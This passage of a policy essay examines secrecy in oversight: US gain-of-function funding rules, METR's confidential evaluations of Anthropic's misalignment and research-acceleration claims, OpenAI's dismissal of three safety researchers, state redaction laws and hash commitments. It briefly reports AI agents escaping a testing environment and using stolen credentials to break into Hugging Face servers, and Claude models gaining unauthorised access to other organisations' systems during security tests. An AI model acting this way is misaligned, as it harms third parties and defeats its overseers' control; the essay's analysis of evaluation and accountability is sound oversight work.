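Osterholm's point about conflicts of interest is the most persuasive. NIH had funded the research and its staff planned the meeting, so it had reasons to want the dispute over. This does not prove that the meeting was biased, and the six dissenters were evidently free to disagree. But the vote would have been tied if three members of the majority had switched sides, so the choice of speakers could have mattered.

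Because of secrecy, Patterson could not properly answer the complaint about the briefing and could say only that other people had liked it. The board members were the kind of cleared readers whom Deeks recommends, and at least one of them did object, but the public found out only through a leak. The leak also did harm, because Osterholm's letter, though a complaint about procedure, drew attention to an unpublished result that Fouchier had described in the closed meeting.

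### What US rules now require

US rules now focus on whether the government should fund such experiments at all. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Broadly, this means research that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could seriously harm society. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

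The order called for a public source of information about this research, including projects the government had stopped, where the law allowed. It did not require officials to tell a researcher why they had stopped a project, and it created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* set the permanent rules in July 2026, prohibiting federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. A new review body must examine any project that might fall into that category and advise the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Agencies had until 18 October to create the body. The 2025 suspension continues until the body exists and the agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

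The policy requires the review body to report publicly on its recommendations once a year, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security, business secrets or personal information. It does not require the body to publish its votes or dissents, and it requires no one to explain a refusal to the applicant. The Administrative Procedure Act may still entitle a rejected applicant to a brief statement of the grounds. But an agency might satisfy the Act by writing that the project meets the definition of dangerous research, without telling the applicant which part of the experiment to change.

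Hazardous information rarely justifies such a short answer, because the applicant designed the experiment and usually understands it better than the reviewers do. The policy includes "an information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, so an agency may refuse a project because of what others could learn from it. The agency could normally explain that concern to the applicant in private and publish only the category.

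Classified evidence remains a problem. The review body must give intelligence and law enforcement agencies a chance to contribute information, but it need not disclose whether that information affected its advice. The policy does address one of Osterholm's complaints by requiring the body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. That requirement does not expressly cover outside experts who brief the members.

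The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers, so the government would still have to persuade an editor to omit details from a paper like Fouchier's. The government has more control over scientists it funds, because it can make limits on sharing information a condition of the grant before the experiments begin. The applicant would know about those limits, but the policy does not require anyone to explain them to the public.

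## METR, Anthropic and OpenAI: outside evaluators who see what the public does not

The US biosecurity board published its reasons in the bird flu dispute but never explained how much a classified briefing had influenced them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has negotiated the right to disclose similar information about its own findings. It reads an AI company's confidential material and publishes a judgement on it. The company can remove passages before publication, but METR may say that it did so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material.

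METR cannot block a model's release or remove an executive. It is a little like a special advocate in a British court, except that the company, not a judge, decides what stays secret.

### The terms of access

METR had much weaker rights when it started. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect whether a company released a model.

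In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and has them publish evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis but can still require redactions, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

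Anthropic thus has the final say over what METR must leave out. METR published two major pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn, on different terms:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend | How much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI |
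| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, about fifteen staff interviews and the internal risk report |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | It could veto publication or redact anything. | It could redact any non-public information. |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### The October review of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from problems it knows about. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

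In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

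A board deciding whether to release the next model would want to know why the current model's risk is low. If good safeguards keep it low, the next model may be about as safe, but if the models are merely too weak to do much damage, the risk will rise as they improve.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who haven't seen the examples at least learn from this to trust the monitoring less.

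The review was fairly light. Its only evidence was a document that Anthropic's staff had written, so the reviewers could find gaps in the argument but could easily have missed a problem the document never mentioned. Anthropic did not use its veto. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but reports that it changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who may write a milder first draft because of it, and readers cannot tell whether this happened.

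### The November assessment of research acceleration

METR next investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This affects safety because a company whose models help build better models may advance faster than anyone can test the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They saw data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

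METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe that the pace of progress has doubled or that it has barely changed.

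METR relied more on evidence it could not publish. In a notice at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Amodei gave no such list when he announced Anthropic's training delay later that month.

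Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason covers both trade secrets and hazardous information, because a rival that learned a training method might take customers from Anthropic and might also build a dangerous model sooner. Outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered more for any given passage. They might reasonably accept more secrecy to prevent a dangerous race than to protect Anthropic's sales.

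According to Mowshowitz, one redaction covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. This analysis could show a competitor where to invest, but legislators would also need it to judge how much time they have. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could read the evidence in private, so Anthropic's concern about rivals would be a weak reason to refuse.

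Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but the experiments on foreign policy information found that people tend to think more highly of information they believe to be secret. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it.

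That warning shows how much METR asks of its readers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity by a METR employee, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie. But they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra gives three reasons:

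- Companies would learn from one another how to make AI safer, since it is legally and socially difficult for competitors to share details in private.
- Outside scientists could contribute. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees from moving fast.
- Everyone could see which evaluators do good work, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

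Six weeks later METR published a report without its most important evidence. Cotra's first reason supports teaching competitors, which Anthropic's ground for redaction rules out, so the two seem to conflict. They conflict less if evaluators separate safety methods from methods of making models more capable, because a better way to monitor models is worth sharing even with a rival. Most of what METR studied in November concerned capabilities, so that work was an unusually bad case for openness.

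### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the day it published the assessment, METR published a review of the August risk report's claims about automated research. This gave outsiders a rare look at how a company's public and private accounts differed.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

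The number mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was probably true, but it left out the company's doubt about whether its speed-up was slightly above or below two. Disclosing that doubt seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build a better model.

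In both the October and November reviews, METR found that private material was less reassuring than the public version. These two examples are a good reason to have someone compare the two versions. They do not show that Anthropic redacts to protect its reputation, since it had written down its doubts and shown them to an evaluator. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared them and judged the redactions justified on balance. For the risk report of February 2026, however, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

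### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also get information from a company's employees, who may be unsure what they are allowed to share. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

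On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It did not say what the information was or who received it.

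The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and the company gave him no further details.
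- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
- OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies and committed a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

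The public learned only the general category of OpenAI's reason. The company was more specific about what the reason was not, as it had been in 2023 when it told staff that Altman's removal had nothing to do with safety practices.

### What an employer can prove

OpenAI could have supported much of its account without releasing anything confidential. It could have published the policy and shown that it was in force before the researchers shared anything. It could also have described what each person did without revealing the content, for example "sent an internal document to an outside group without the required approval". Balesni's claim that he removed the sensitive details is even easier to test, because a neutral reader could take an afternoon to compare the original document with the version he shared.

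METR presumably has a record of what Korbak told it. Its confidentiality duties may prevent it from discussing this, but OpenAI could permit it to say whether what he said went beyond the investigation. METR would not be an entirely neutral witness, because it wants company employees to speak freely.

Motive is much harder to prove. If OpenAI published every document the researchers had shared, and each turned out to be extremely sensitive, that would show that they broke an important rule but not that OpenAI dismissed them for breaking it. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic might wait for a real mistake. Better evidence would be when the investigation began, who asked for it, and what happened to other employees who broke the same rule. OpenAI could let an outside lawyer examine that evidence and publish the findings, but the lawyer would need more independence than WilmerHale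 had after Altman's return.

Secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold details from the researchers, since they already know what they shared. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI gave him too little information to defend himself.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If such a report contributed to an employee's dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can receive confidential documents under seal. But the law does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive a protected report, so an employee who talks only to METR may not be covered.

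The researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That would also hinder evaluators, who rely on what employees tell them. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, and employees often know which document an outsider should ask for. A company that invites an evaluator should therefore tell its staff in writing what they may share and whom to ask when they are unsure.

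### Redaction rules in California and New York

SB 53 also limits what developers may redact. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, and it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one. They may redact these documents only where necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect trade secrets
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity
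- to protect public safety
- to protect US national security
- to comply with federal or state law

A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it could write, "We removed two paragraphs about a weakness in our server security because they would help someone steal the model." The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

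New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, and employee or customer privacy, and to withhold information restricted by law. It required them to keep the full protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to SB 53, adopting that law's duty to describe and justify redactions and its five-year retention period.

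These rules make a developer state a reason for each redaction, and an investigator can later check that reason against the full text. But California does not require anyone independent to do this, and "trade secrets" can cover much of what happens inside an AI company.

The laws also govern what developers publish, so they do not directly limit what Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The agreement between the two organisations governs those redactions. In one respect that agreement is better for readers than SB 53, because METR can tell them whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing a redaction accurately, without disclosing that its whole argument depends on the removed material.

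### Sealing a document with a hash

A rule that companies must keep the full text is less useful if they can quietly rewrite it. A hash commitment would reveal any changes. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it.

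A safety committee could use a hash like this:

1. In March it blocks a model and writes down its full reasons. It adds a long random number to the file and calculates the hash.
2. It publishes the hash with its announcement. The hash reveals nothing about the reasons.
3. In September, when the danger has passed, it publishes the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If the committee has changed even a comma, the result will not match the one from March.

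The random number prevents outsiders from confirming a guess about the file's contents. Without it, someone who suspected that the file contained only the words "risk of biological misuse" could hash that phrase and see whether it matched. If part of the file must stay secret for longer, the committee can hash each paragraph separately and reveal only the paragraphs that are safe to disclose.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it described software flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. Many were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of documents about some of the flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Readers could then confirm that the company had not invented or improved its findings afterwards.

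A hash would have been useful in several of the disputes with the government. If the Commerce Department had published one with its order against Fable 5, it could later have shown that it had assessed the model before sending the letter. The Pentagon would have had difficulty complying with a rule requiring a hash with every such decision, because it wrote its main memorandum only after announcing Anthropic's designation.

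A hash proves only that a document existed by a certain date. The reasons in it may be foolish or dishonest, and an official who wants a pretext can write it before the announcement. They could also seal two contradictory explanations and later open the more convenient one, so the rule should allow only one set of reasons for each decision. It should also set a release date, because no one has to open the file just because its hash exists.

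These limits mattered less for Anthropic's software flaws because once the company releases a document, programmers can test whether the flaw is real. A committee's reasons are harder to test, so someone still has to read and judge them.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets most of this standard. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the November assessment. Anthropic did let METR use its models for free, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR says several AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This benefit is modest, and METR depends much more on access to confidential information, because it could not do this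 work if companies stopped inviting it.

So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Among other problems, it had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original, so Anthropic could not hide the mistakes in the first version of its report by correcting them.

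But in all three of the 2026 reviews discussed here, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The models may well have been safe, as other evidence suggested in May. But outsiders learn little from an endorsement if the evaluator would give it in any case, and they have not yet seen METR tell Anthropic that a risk is unacceptable. METR's criticisms of the evidence are therefore more informative than its overall verdicts.

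A company can also influence the result through what it hands over, sometimes by accident. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

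This supports Deeks's argument that people work more carefully when they expect a critical reader. But METR might never have known that transcripts were missing if Anthropic's staff had not noticed. METR acknowledges similar weaknesses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

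METR's confidentiality precautions lower the risk of a leak, but they also leave few colleagues able to check its most sensitive work for mistakes. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

More evaluators would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two evaluators ran the same test and disagreed, outsiders would learn something even if both had to keep the details secret, although Anthropic would still be choosing both evaluators.

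In a White House accord, AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators, but a company that dislikes the results could stop cooperating. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let a judge or regulator settle disputes over redactions. That would probably produce better public reports, although companies might respond by writing less down. Anthropic, for example, recorded its doubt about the factor of two in a document whose readers it could choose. If it had expected a regulator to publish that document, its lawyers might have advised leaving the doubt out.
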